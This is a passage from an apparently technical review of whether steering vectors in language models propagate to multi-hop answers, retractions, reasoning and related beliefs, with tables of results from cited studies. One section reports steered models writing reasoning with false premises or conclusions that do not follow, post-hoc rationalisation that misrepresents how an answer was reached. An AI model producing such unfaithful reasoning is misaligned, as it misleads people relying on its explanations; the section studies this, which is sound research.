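Attention has to carry the bridge to the place where the second lookup happens. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) searches for the attention heads that do this by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring the effect on three kinds of question: those that ask for the bridge, those that need the bridge to reach an answer, and those that state the bridge. Replacing a head that carries the bridge should affect the first two kinds but not the third. In one case, the question asked in Korean for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, and the activation at a layer containing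 such a head made the model write the bridge, "Australia", in English. Such a head would be a natural target for a vector meant to change the middle step.

### A word to say or an entity to look up

Layer order can't be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also included two-step questions about 450 other invented couples in the training data, so the models could learn the task. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born, and asked the same kind of question about 242 more couples.

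Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so timing alone should have left accuracy near 50%.

Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help. They suggest that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" produces a representation of Hay that works for saying the name, while looking up Hay's birthplace needs one that works as an input. When the model writes "Hay" and reads it back, it converts the first representation into the second.

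They tried to supply the missing representation with an extra training signal at layer 10, which pushed the activation towards the name as either an output or an input. That failed too, but the failure is weak evidence against their hypothesis because the signal didn't carry over to the test questions.

Models did much better when one of the facts came from ordinary training. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on made-up facts about fictional people, such as their favourite programming languages and countries of birth, then asked about real properties of those languages and countries. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions. It could have answered roughly 65% if it had always combined the facts it recalled, so it combined them in about a third of the cases where it could have. A steered fact about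 the Eiffel Tower resembles this case, since the model learned in ordinary training which river runs through Rome.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026) found a different cause in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch. The model learned two groups of single facts, but saw two-step questions built only from the first group. After long training, it could answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the first group, but accuracy stayed near chance if that fact came from the other group.

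The problem was in the upper layers, not in the representation of the bridge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that representation at layer 5 with one produced by a different fact about the same entity, the fully trained model usually still gave the right answer. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to turn it into a word, not to look up anything about the entity. Training the upper layers to use the missing facts in internal form substantially improved the results. So did making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. Like back-patching, this sharing lets the model process an intermediate result with the layers that do the first lookup.

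### Replacing the bridge on a larger scale

The most useful evidence for steering comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026). Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on changed facts, such as making someone a citizen of Japan, and then asked questions such as who leads that person's country. The test used 213 MQuAKE questions whose answers are not the inserted object. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of these questions. In a quarter to a half of the errors, they gave the middle step as the answer, such as "Japan" instead of a head of state.

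Shi then replaced the activation at the end of the bridge phrase, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. The replacement was the activation that the unedited model produces when it reads the new entity in "This is about Japan". The scores below are for questions written as sentences to complete:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 51% | 43% | 45% |
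| Unedited model, bridge replaced | 68% | 57% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned models, bridge replaced | 54–55% | 35–45% | 45–51% |

Without the replacement, the fine-tuned models scored between 21% and 28%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

The middle row shows the effect of steering alone, since those models' weights are unchanged. The models gave the answer that fits the new bridge more often than they answered the original questions from their own knowledge, probably because the replacement did the first hop for them. The second hop therefore works well if the right kind of representation arrives early enough. But Shi inserted the bridge into each question separately, so the result doesn't show that a model steered to accept "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would find Rome by itself when a question mentions only "the tower's city".

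Shi also varied the layer in a separate test on unedited models. The prompt contained a description of the true bridge, and Shi inserted the model's own representation of that entity at the end of the description. Insertion worked best in early to middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B), where it raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. This was close to the 22–34% the models reached when the question named the entity. Insertion in late layers failed.

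Later tokens kept drawing information from the bridge phrase for much longer, up to about layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A replacement should therefore appear early and persist. After fine-tuning, the activation at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, even though the model could state the new fact.

Shi's remedy, a training method called LEGIBLE, adds a penalty when the bridge phrase's activation doesn't resemble the new entity's at that layer. Across the question formats, it raised accuracy from about 30% to between 62% and 71%. LEGIBLE edits weights, but it suggests a better way to choose a steering vector. A researcher could move the activation for "the Eiffel Tower's city" towards the one the model produces when it reads about Rome, instead of finding a vector that makes the model say "Rome".

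### Longer chains

Each additional step leaves less room for an intervention. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts and on questions with two, three or four steps. In the larger of their two datasets, 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on new two-step questions. Three-step questions required ten times as many training questions, and four-step questions required a hundred times as many. With only fifty times as many, four-step accuracy was 6.3%.

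Yao and colleagues traced most of this need for more questions to the number of possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations in a four-step chain were always the same, the original 20,000 questions were enough. The successful models found the intermediate entities one after another in successive layers, and the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of steps. In such a model, a steering vector for the second entity would have to act after the first lookup and before the third.

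Large pretrained models don't always work in this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. On four-step questions in Llama, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's last token at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions.

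Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and that later attention selects among them. If so, some answers to longer questions may come partly from direct associations with the words in the prompt. Replacing one bridge entity could then leave the answer unchanged even if the replacement was made early enough, so two-step questions are a cleaner test of steering.

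### What timing predicts for a steered fact

The model's next word depends on the last layer, so a vector at any layer can change the answer to a direct question. A two-step answer also depends on a lookup partway through. The predictions for a vector meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome are therefore:

| When the vector acts | City of the Eiffel Tower | River in that city |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model has retrieved Paris | Rome, unless later layers restore Paris | Tiber, unless later layers restore Paris |
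| After it has retrieved Paris but before the river lookup | Rome | Tiber |
| After the river lookup | Rome | Seine, or "Rome" if the push is strong |

The first row allows for a later layer undoing the change, as happened with a change to the board in Othello-GPT. The second row depends on the vector representing Rome in a form the lookup can use. Even a well-timed vector could fail if it only makes the word "Rome" more likely.

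Several experiments in earlier sections fit the pattern in the last row. SAKE acts after the last layer, and Jumle's shifts act in the last few layers. He and colleagues' edits to the first fact in a chain worked much worse in a late layer than in an early one. None of these results separates the effect of timing from other differences between the interventions.

A cleaner test would add a vector at one layer at a time and adjust its strength until the direct answer changes equally often at every layer. If timing is the cause, the two-step score should fall at the layers where the second lookup ends, while the direct score stays the same. Among the wrong answers, "Seine" would mean that the old bridge still determined the answer, and "Rome" would mean that the vector had pushed its own word into the output.

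It also matters which token the vector is added to. In a question about the river in the Eiffel Tower's city, the bridge entity, Paris, should form at the end of the phrase that describes the city. A vector added only at the last token of the prompt misses that position, although it might still work if it is added before the second lookup happens at the last token.

### With and without written steps

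A vector added too late in the network to change a multi-hop answer directly can still change it if the model writes out the intermediate steps. If the vector makes the model write "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the model can then use "Rome" from its own text to answer "Tiber".

In Balesni and colleagues' tests with invented couples, models scored at chance when they answered immediately but had high accuracy when they wrote out their steps. If a steered model succeeds only when it writes out its steps, the intervention has changed what the model writes, and the model has then reasoned from that text. That still matters for its behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model used the new location in its internal lookup.

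Researchers should therefore ask each question both with and without written steps. Without steps, the model has to start its answer with the first word it writes. With steps, researchers can remove the vector as soon as the model has written the city. If the model still answers "Tiber", the vector can't have been pushing directly towards that word at the end.

### When a failure counts

Unsteered models often fail these questions too. In Liu and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B could recall all the separate facts for 1,029 two-step questions but correctly answered only 609 (59%). GPT-J correctly answered 44% of the questions whose facts it could recall. Newer models can do better. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60%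 of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

A wrong answer to a two-step question is evidence against propagation only if the model can answer the same question with the new fact in its prompt. Checking that it knows each fact separately is not enough. Suppose steering changed the direct answer for 100 two-step questions, and the model knows the second fact in each. It answers 40 correctly with the new fact in the prompt, and 20 of those 40 with steering. The propagation rate is 20% over all 100 questions but 50% over the 40 it could answer with the fact in the prompt. Steering may not be the reason it fails the other 60, since it also fails them with the fact in the prompt.

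The prompted and steered conditions must use the same answer format. If the model writes out its steps when the fact is in the prompt but has to answer immediately when steered, the ceiling will be too high. The prompt should also contain only the steered proposition, not the second fact. Balesni and colleagues' models could chain invented facts when both were in the prompt, because attention could retrieve them from there instead of from the weights.

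Even a fair in-context ceiling gives the prompt one advantage, because "Rome" enters at the first layer and is always in time for the second lookup. Replacing the bridge, as Shi did, gives a second comparison that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model answers "Tiber" when a researcher inserts Rome at the bridge phrase, but not when the researcher steers the fact that the tower is in Rome, then the second lookup works but the steered fact isn't supplying the bridge.

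## Do steered judgements spread to related opinions and written reasoning?

If a tower is in Rome, it must be in Italy, but most judgements have looser consequences. A model that judges its own answer wrong should retract it, although logic doesn't require it to write anything more. If it judges an action appropriate, it should have some reason, but the judgement doesn't determine which one. If it calls itself conscious, it could still either affirm or deny that a cheetah has emotions.

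Researchers have steered all three kinds of judgement, and the effects spread well beyond the targeted question. The cause is harder to determine, because an answer can change without following from the steered judgement.

### Taking back an answer

Language models sometimes give an answer that they could identify as wrong. Asked for a politician born in New York City, a model may name Hillary Clinton, yet correctly answer in a separate conversation that she was born elsewhere. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected such answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and added an equal number of correct answers. They placed each answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer, meaning acknowledge unprompted that it was wrong.

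Their steering vector was the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers to unrelated general-knowledge questions. Yang and Jia subtracted it to push a model towards judging its answer wrong and added it to push the other way, in both cases only at the last token of the answer. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each model retracted:

| Model | No steering | Steered towards "wrong" | Steered towards "right" |
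|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |

A second set of questions asked for a child of a named parent, such as Joe Jackson. On these questions, pushing towards "wrong" raised the rates from 1.5–14.8% to 70.0–76.8%.

Steering towards "wrong" also made the three models retract about 87%, 82% and 70% of their correct answers on the birthplace questions, as the precision figures in Yang and Jia imply. So the vector didn't help the models find their mistakes. This is still consistent with propagation, since a model that accepts that its answer is wrong should retract it even if the answer is right. But a general push towards denial would produce the same numbers.

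### Two routes to a retraction

The vector changed how often Llama stopped immediately after answering the birthplace questions. It did so 74% of the time without steering, 0.2% when steered towards "wrong", and 99% when steered towards "right". A model that keeps writing often adds the person's birthplace or profession, and can then compare it with the question. The change in stopping can't explain the result for Qwen, which stopped immediately after only 0.3% of its answers even without steering.

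The other route is through attention. Yang and Jia also ran a version in which they added "is" after the answer themselves, so that the vector could not directly determine the next word. Llama then retracted 57% of its wrong answers without steering and 97% with it, so the effect must have reached later tokens.

When a later token attends to the answer, a weight determines how much it draws from there, and a value vector determines what it draws. To separate the two, the researchers copied each from a steered run into an unsteered one. Copying the weights of the 48 most affected attention heads raised the retraction rate only from 57% to 59%, whereas copying the value vectors raised it to 98%. This suggests that steering worked mainly by changing the value vectors. They accounted for less of the effect on the questions about parents, where copying them raised the rate from 14% to 56%, compared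 with 82% for full steering. In Olmo, the researchers had to more than triple the strength before steering worked with "is" in place. At its original strength, the steering vector had acted mostly on the next word in that model.

The same vector also had some effect on mathematics. For 188 problems that Llama had got wrong, the researchers steered it towards "wrong" at the first mistaken token and the nine tokens before it. In one problem, a download has to start again from the beginning, but Llama had written that only 60% of the file remained. With steering, it corrected this to the full 200 GB. Steering towards "wrong" led Llama to the right answer in 38% of the problems. Steering towards "right" also fixed 18%, so some of the gain may come simply from disturbing the text.

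A model that takes back a correct answer and tries to explain why must either claim something false, such as a wrong birthplace, or give an explanation that doesn't support the retraction.

### Reasons for a steered conclusion

Both kinds of explanation appear in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the current version of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Cox et al. studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a statement about sports is plausible, an action is socially appropriate, or a conclusion fits a short logic puzzle.

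The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but a probe could often predict the answer from the last token before the reasoning began. Its AUROC was at least 0.81 on three of the tasks. It was lower, at 0.69 to 0.88, on the logic puzzles, where most of the models benefited from working through the steps. For questions that a model had answered correctly, the researchers then added the probe's direction at every token of the reply to push the model towards the wrong answer. They had shuffled which letter stood for "yes", so a preference for one letter can't explain the changed answers.

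Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the reasoning in cases where the answer had changed. It checked whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from what the model had written. A random sample of 200 cases divided as follows:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

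Cox and colleagues call the 47 cases confabulation and the 40 cases non-entailment. More than half of the sample had both faults. The proportions are approximate, because GPT-5-mini gave the same label in only 81.5% of cases when it judged them again. They also combine results from different models, tasks and steering strengths, and stronger steering produced more cases with both faults.

In non-entailment, the steered model repeats the premises correctly but gives an answer that doesn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected that same statement. In confabulation, the model also misstates the premises. In one puzzle about golfers, Mel finished above Ada. When steered towards accepting that Ada came first, Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote that Ada had finished above Mel.

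This looks like a spread backward, from the conclusion to the premises. Logic sometimes requires such a revision. For example, a model that accepts that Ada came first has to give up the premise that Mel finished above her. In other cases, the false premise supports the conclusion but isn't required by it. When steered to approve of "telling on people", the same model described it as whistleblowing. Telling on people could be appropriate for many other reasons, so approving of it doesn't imply that it is whistleblowing.

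The order of events is uncertain, however. The false premise comes before the answer in the text, and the vector acts on both. The vector might have produced the false premise directly, and the model might then have reasoned from it to the answer. Cox and colleagues argue against this by pointing to cases of non-entailment, where the answer changed without support from the reasoning. These cases show that the vector can affect the answer directly, but not that it did so in the 47 confabulated cases.

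Another of their experiments is a reason for caution. Without steering, they replaced models' correct reasoning with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, and the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms and 10% to 38% on social judgements. False premises can therefore change an answer even when they don't come from steering. To test for backward spread, a researcher could put the puzzle and the conclusion in the prompt, steer the conclusion there, remove the vector, and then ask whether Mel finished above Ada.

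The finding may also apply only to models that tend to settle on an answer early. Steering changed few answers in GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

### From "I am conscious" to vampires

Judgements about consciousness have produced the widest spread so far. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, steered Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models towards saying that they are conscious. Their vector is the difference of means between replies that claim consciousness and replies that deny it, from a public set of about 3,100 examples. They added it at one layer, at every token, and asked the models to rate how far various things have intentions, emotions, free will or consciousness. These are the average ratings from 0 to 10:

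| What the models rated | No steering | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 7.04 | +4.87 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | +4.54 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 6.82 | +4.94 |
| Nature, such as mountains and the wind | 2.26 | 6.99 | +4.73 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | +3.50 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | +0.11 |

Belief in 13 supernatural or disputed things, such as ghosts and astrology, rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. Belief in God also rose slightly. Kim and colleagues got smaller increases by removing the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests. They conclude that training a model to deny its own consciousness also suppresses ordinary human beliefs about other minds and the supernatural, though they say their experiments don't establish the causal path.

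The ratings suggest a simpler explanation. The model is a chatbot, so if it is conscious, at least one chatbot is. Its consciousness would not imply that televisions or the wind are conscious. Yet the rating for chatbots rose no more than the ratings for technology and nature. All the steered averages ended up around 7, where the rating for humans already was, so the lack of change for humans is poor evidence that the effect was selective.

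The supernatural questions show this even more clearly. After steering, all 13 items averaged between 2.05 and 2.16, just above the answer "probably does exist". Before steering, vampires averaged 0.84 and hypnotism 1.82. If steering had made the models more open to unseen minds, we would still expect them to find hypnotism more likely than vampires. A vector that favours one mildly positive answer would produce the pattern Kim and colleagues found.

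They wrote control questions about non-mental properties, such as how durable a robot is, but used them only to compare directions inside Llama, not to check whether steering raised the ratings.

Kim and colleagues' last experiment is some evidence that steering doesn't simply make the models agree more. On 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, steering moved the models' answers closer to people's. Some questions have opposite wording, such as whether respondents expect good things to happen to them and whether they rarely count on good things happening. A model that agreed with both would match most people on only one. However, Kim and colleagues report the results by topic and don't separate the two kinds of wording. The prompt also allowed the models to choose a neutral option if they had reservations, so part of the change may be that the steered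 models chose that option less often.

Steering also lowered the models' accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on one of Kim and colleagues' two tests of reasoning about what other people think, although they say it did not impair this ability.

### Does the model have a passport?

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tried to use the same method to study how models judge spiritual claims. The vector came from the same public examples, but the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Guan asked them about mental attributes, such as having feelings, and attributes they plainly lack, such as holding a passport or driver's license.

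In both models, steering moved ratings of mental attributes and false non-mental attributes by almost the same amount. For Qwen, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points for the mental attributes and 3.4 for the non-mental ones, on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen's accuracy on general-knowledge questions did not change, so ordinary confusion is unlikely to explain the shift.

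Guan traces the problem to the examples. In almost all of them, the model claims a mental attribute in one kind of reply and denies it in the other. The average difference between the two kinds of reply therefore combines "I am conscious" with "yes, I have that". Tests limited to mental attributes can't separate the two.

The effect also went beyond descriptions of the model itself. Guan gave Llama claims about an invented village, such as that a summer fever started in the goat pens or that spirits had sent it. Adding the vector raised the average credence by 22 points out of 100 for natural explanations and by 38 for spiritual ones. The spiritual claims started near zero and so had more room to rise, and a third of the replies gave no final answer, so the larger rise for spirits may not reflect a special link between consciousness and the supernatural.

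Kim and colleagues found that adding their vector changes answers on many subjects in three models, with few exceptions, but their experiment can't establish that the belief "I am conscious" caused those changes. Guan found that a vector built in the same way can act as a general push to claim attributes, and that accurate general knowledge doesn't rule this out. The same may not have happened in Kim and colleagues' models, since Guan used other models and describes the runs as exploratory. Asking the original three steered models about passports would settle the question with little extra work.

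### Concepts that move together

Even a vector with no general push towards "yes" can affect more than its target. In *Stories in Space*, steering a model towards sadness also changed how angry a story seemed to it. The researchers asked the model to rate six emotions after each sentence, then made one map of the emotions from these ratings and another from the model's activations. The distances between emotions on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. Steering moved the model's reading of a story towards the chosen emotion's region of the map, and the researchers could predict the effects from the map's layout.

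This kind of spread can be reasonable. Sad stories may well be angrier than average, so learning that a story is sad gives a reader some reason to expect anger. People who see minds in non-human things are more likely to hold supernatural beliefs, and a model trained on human writing could have learned that connection. The graded score described earlier can show whether a steered change is larger than such connections justify.

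### Implication, association and agreement

A steered judgement can therefore spread in three ways. With implication, the answers change because the judgement makes them true or false. With association, answers about related concepts change whether or not the judgement bears on them. With a general tendency to agree, the model accepts more of whatever anyone asks about. For a model steered to accept "I am conscious", they predict the following changes in how strongly it agrees:

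| Question | Implication | Association | Tendency to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have experiences? | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Does the ocean have consciousness? | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Do you hold a passport? | No change | Little or no change | Rises |
| Are you a machine with no inner experience? | Falls | Unclear | Rises |

The question about experiences checks whether steering worked, but the answer doesn't distinguish between the explanations. The passport question isolates the tendency to agree, because its claim is false and unrelated to consciousness. The last question is the best test of implication, because its claim is on the same subject but is false if the steered belief is true. Association could push that answer either way. For example, Jumle's stored dislike of jazz made a model more likely to recommend jazz, because the vector mostly represented the topic.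 Balanced yes/no questions help for the same reason, but both questions in a pair are usually about the steered proposition, so an unrelated false claim is still needed.

The three can also occur together, so the size of each change matters. For Guan's Qwen model, subtracting the change for false non-mental attributes from the change for mental ones leaves 0.1 points out of 3.5. This comparison is fair only if both ratings could change by the same amount. A researcher could also remove the general push from the vector itself. They would add examples in which the model claims or denies ordinary attributes, then subtract the direction these share with the consciousness examples.

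Retraction experiments need a similar control for a tendency to deny. Yang and Jia suggest extending their work to longer answers, such as a list of 15 politicians born in New York City. A researcher could then apply the steering vector to only one name. If the vector changes the model's judgement of that name, the model should retract it and keep the other 14.

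## What does partial propagation show about how beliefs are stored?

Many of the interventions described so far changed a model's answer to a direct question but only some of the answers that depend on it. At least four explanations could account for this partial propagation. One is that models store what they know in unconnected pieces, and some of the others concern the intervention more than the model.

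### Four explanations for a partial score

The model may store the same fact separately for different questions. One part of the network might supply "Paris" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's city, while another independently supplies "France" when asked for its country. A vector that changes the answer about the city would then not change the answer about the country. The best evidence for this comes from weight edits, which spread more readily between facts that depend on similar weights.

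Alternatively, the model may store the location only once, with the vector acting at the wrong token or in too late a layer. Weight edits by He and colleagues support this explanation, because editing the first fact in a chain worked much worse in a late layer than in an early one.

The original fact may also remain in the model and compete with the steered one, as when a later layer of Othello-GPT restored the old colour of an edited disc. But this can't explain every failure. Jumle's models had no stored name for the user's dog, yet steering still failed to make them use "Pepper". And if the original fact had remained after the failed ROME edits that Cohen and colleagues examined, LLaMA should have given the old answer, but in most cases it did not.

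Finally, the vector may be so large that it produces the direct answer without the model's usual computation. For example, the function vectors in Shih and colleagues' word tasks had almost no effect when scaled down to the size of the natural change.

| Explanation | Likely wrong answer to "Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city?" | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Seine | A vector fitted only to the question about the city also changes the country and the river |
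| Wrong place or too late | Seine or Rome | Steering earlier, at the token where the city should form, doesn't help |
| Competing original | Seine | Steering works no better for an invented tower, which has no original location |
| Oversized vector | Rome, or broken text | A vector of natural size changes the city but still not the river |

In each comparison, steering should change the direct answer equally often in both conditions. Three of the explanations predict the answer "Seine", so wrong answers alone can't distinguish between them. Better results for an invented tower would also be hard to interpret, because such a tower has no separately stored country or river to supply the old answers. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a researcher who adds the vector too late may have to make it very large before the direct answer changes.

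### Facts that depend on similar weights

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict which consequences a weight edit would reach. If an edit makes a model say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. They suspected it would do so only if the facts about his citizenship and his language depend on similar weights.

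To measure this, they used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how that probability would change if each weight increased slightly. For a fact x and a related fact y, each with a question q and an answer a, they calculated

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

The score is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, so that the same small weight changes make both answers more likely, and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular.

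They used ROME and MEMIT to make edits from RippleEdits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. For each consequence, they sampled 50 answers and counted how many contained the right one. They also measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the right answer, in absolute terms and relative to the gain for the edited fact. GradSim correlated strongly with success, with coefficients as high as 0.85. For facts that the edit should not have changed, they found no significant correlation.

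GradSim also helped to explain three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated versions were very similar, and the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both.
- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked about DiCaprio's language, the models also tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for this wrong answer was much closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic".
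- **A second language.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits made in one language seldom carried over to the other, and GradSim was mostly near zero.

Qin and colleagues describe these failures as cases of low similarity, but in the negation result, the edit spread to a sentence where it didn't belong because similarity was high. Similar gradients therefore predict that an edit will spread, whether or not it should.

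Some correlation follows from the mathematics. If an edit moved the weights a small distance along the gradient for x, the change in the probability of y's answer would be proportional to the product

∇P(a_x | q_x) · ∇P(a_y | q_y),

which has the same sign as GradSim. ROME and MEMIT don't move the weights in this way, so the result wasn't guaranteed, but it shows which facts change together better than it shows why.

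Low gradient similarity doesn't prove separate storage either. A question about DiCaprio's language also depends on the weights that link Syria to Arabic, so its gradient could differ even if the model stores his citizenship only once. The bilingual result is better evidence because the fact is the same in both languages, but producing a Chinese answer still uses different weights from producing an English one. Qin and colleagues say they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

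Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so applying any of this to steering is an inference. A closer equivalent would use gradients with respect to the activation h at the steered token. Adding a small vector αv there changes the probability of a consequence by about

αv · ∇_h P(a_y | q_y).

A researcher could calculate this for each consequence before steering and check whether it predicts which answers change.

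### Facts that a model can build on

A model may also know a fact well enough to state it but not to learn anything new from it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, published in October, call such facts inert, and call facts that support further generalization active. They tested the difference as follows:

1. Take a relation the model already knows, such as which continent a place is in.
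2. Assign each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia.
3. Fine-tune the model on some of the places. One training sentence might state that in an invented novel, the emblem of Paris shows the crab. The training never mentions continents.
4. Ask for the emblem of a place left out of the training, such as Munich.

To answer "crab", the model has to use information it already has about what Paris and Munich have in common. Mehri and Schütze repeated this with 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but performance on the remaining subjects varied greatly between relations.

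They had measured two properties of each relation before the fine-tuning. Recall was how often the model chose the right answer, such as the right continent, from the possible ones. Linear readability was how well a linear probe could recover that answer from the activation at the subject's last token. The table shows how closely each property was related to later generalization across the relations, with the range over the eleven models:

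| Property before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalization | Correlation after controlling for the other property |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The correlation for readability was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling jointly for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of training text. Replacing the animals with thirteen other kinds of label hardly changed the correlation in the one model where this was tested.

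The models' mistakes followed a similar pattern. If a model gave Munich the zebra, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked which earlier measurement had ranked that answer highly. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the errors between subjects. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors therefore had some other cause.

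The correlation is partly unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model do similar tasks. Each learns from labelled places and then sorts new ones into the same groups. If a linear probe can do this easily, fine-tuning probably can too. The comparison with recall is more informative, because it shows that a model that reliably states a fact may still be unable to use it.

This experiment also changed the model's weights, and it built a new relation on unchanged facts instead of altering a fact and checking its consequences. Mehri and Schütze distinguish this kind of generalization from entailment. Any conclusion about steering is again an inference, but researchers could test it. They could choose relations that a model recalls equally well but that differ in linear readability, steer facts of both kinds until steering succeeds equally often on direct questions, and compare how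 often the changes propagate. If readability made no difference, the experiment's result would not extend to steering.

### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Suppose a probe classifies "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true after steering, but the model still answers "Seine" when asked which river runs through the tower's city. A researcher should check which direction the steering used before concluding that the probe doesn't measure belief.

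Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, published in November, compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ_W describes how the activations vary among answers with the same label. When λ is very large, w_λ points along Δμ. When λ is smaller, it also corrects for variation unrelated to truth.

This correction helps a probe but can hurt steering, as a small example shows. Suppose two numbers in the activations rise equally with a statement's length, and the first is also higher by 1 when the statement is true. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is (1, −1). But true and false statements of equal length differ only by (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which a natural change in truth would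 not affect.

Sadeghi and Becker compared probe directions with the difference of means for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe shifted the model's preference towards the true answer 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions.

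They measured this direct effect, not the consequences of a belief. Even so, a propagation test that fails with a probe's own direction is weak evidence against the probe, because a direction can be good for detecting a belief but poor for changing it. The researcher should repeat the test with the difference-of-means direction. If that test also fails, but the model can use the same fact when it is in the prompt, the evidence against the probe is stronger, though the steering may still have been applied in the wrong place.

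Steering successfully with the difference of means shows that the model uses something that differs between true and false statements, but the probe may be reading a correlate of it. The researcher would also have to show that the probe's output changes when the model's answers do, across negated statements and new subjects.

### The same answer can rest on different evidence

A probe or a direct question measures what a model predicts, but not how firmly it holds that prediction. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the first the content of a belief and the second its weight.

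They used coin tosses because the right answer has a formula. An ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses, and had no reason to expect any particular bias, predicts heads with probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give a predicted probability of heads of 0.5. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The two beliefs start with the same content, but the second has more weight.

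To measure weight, the researchers added m new tosses to the prompt and calculated

w = m × a / S,

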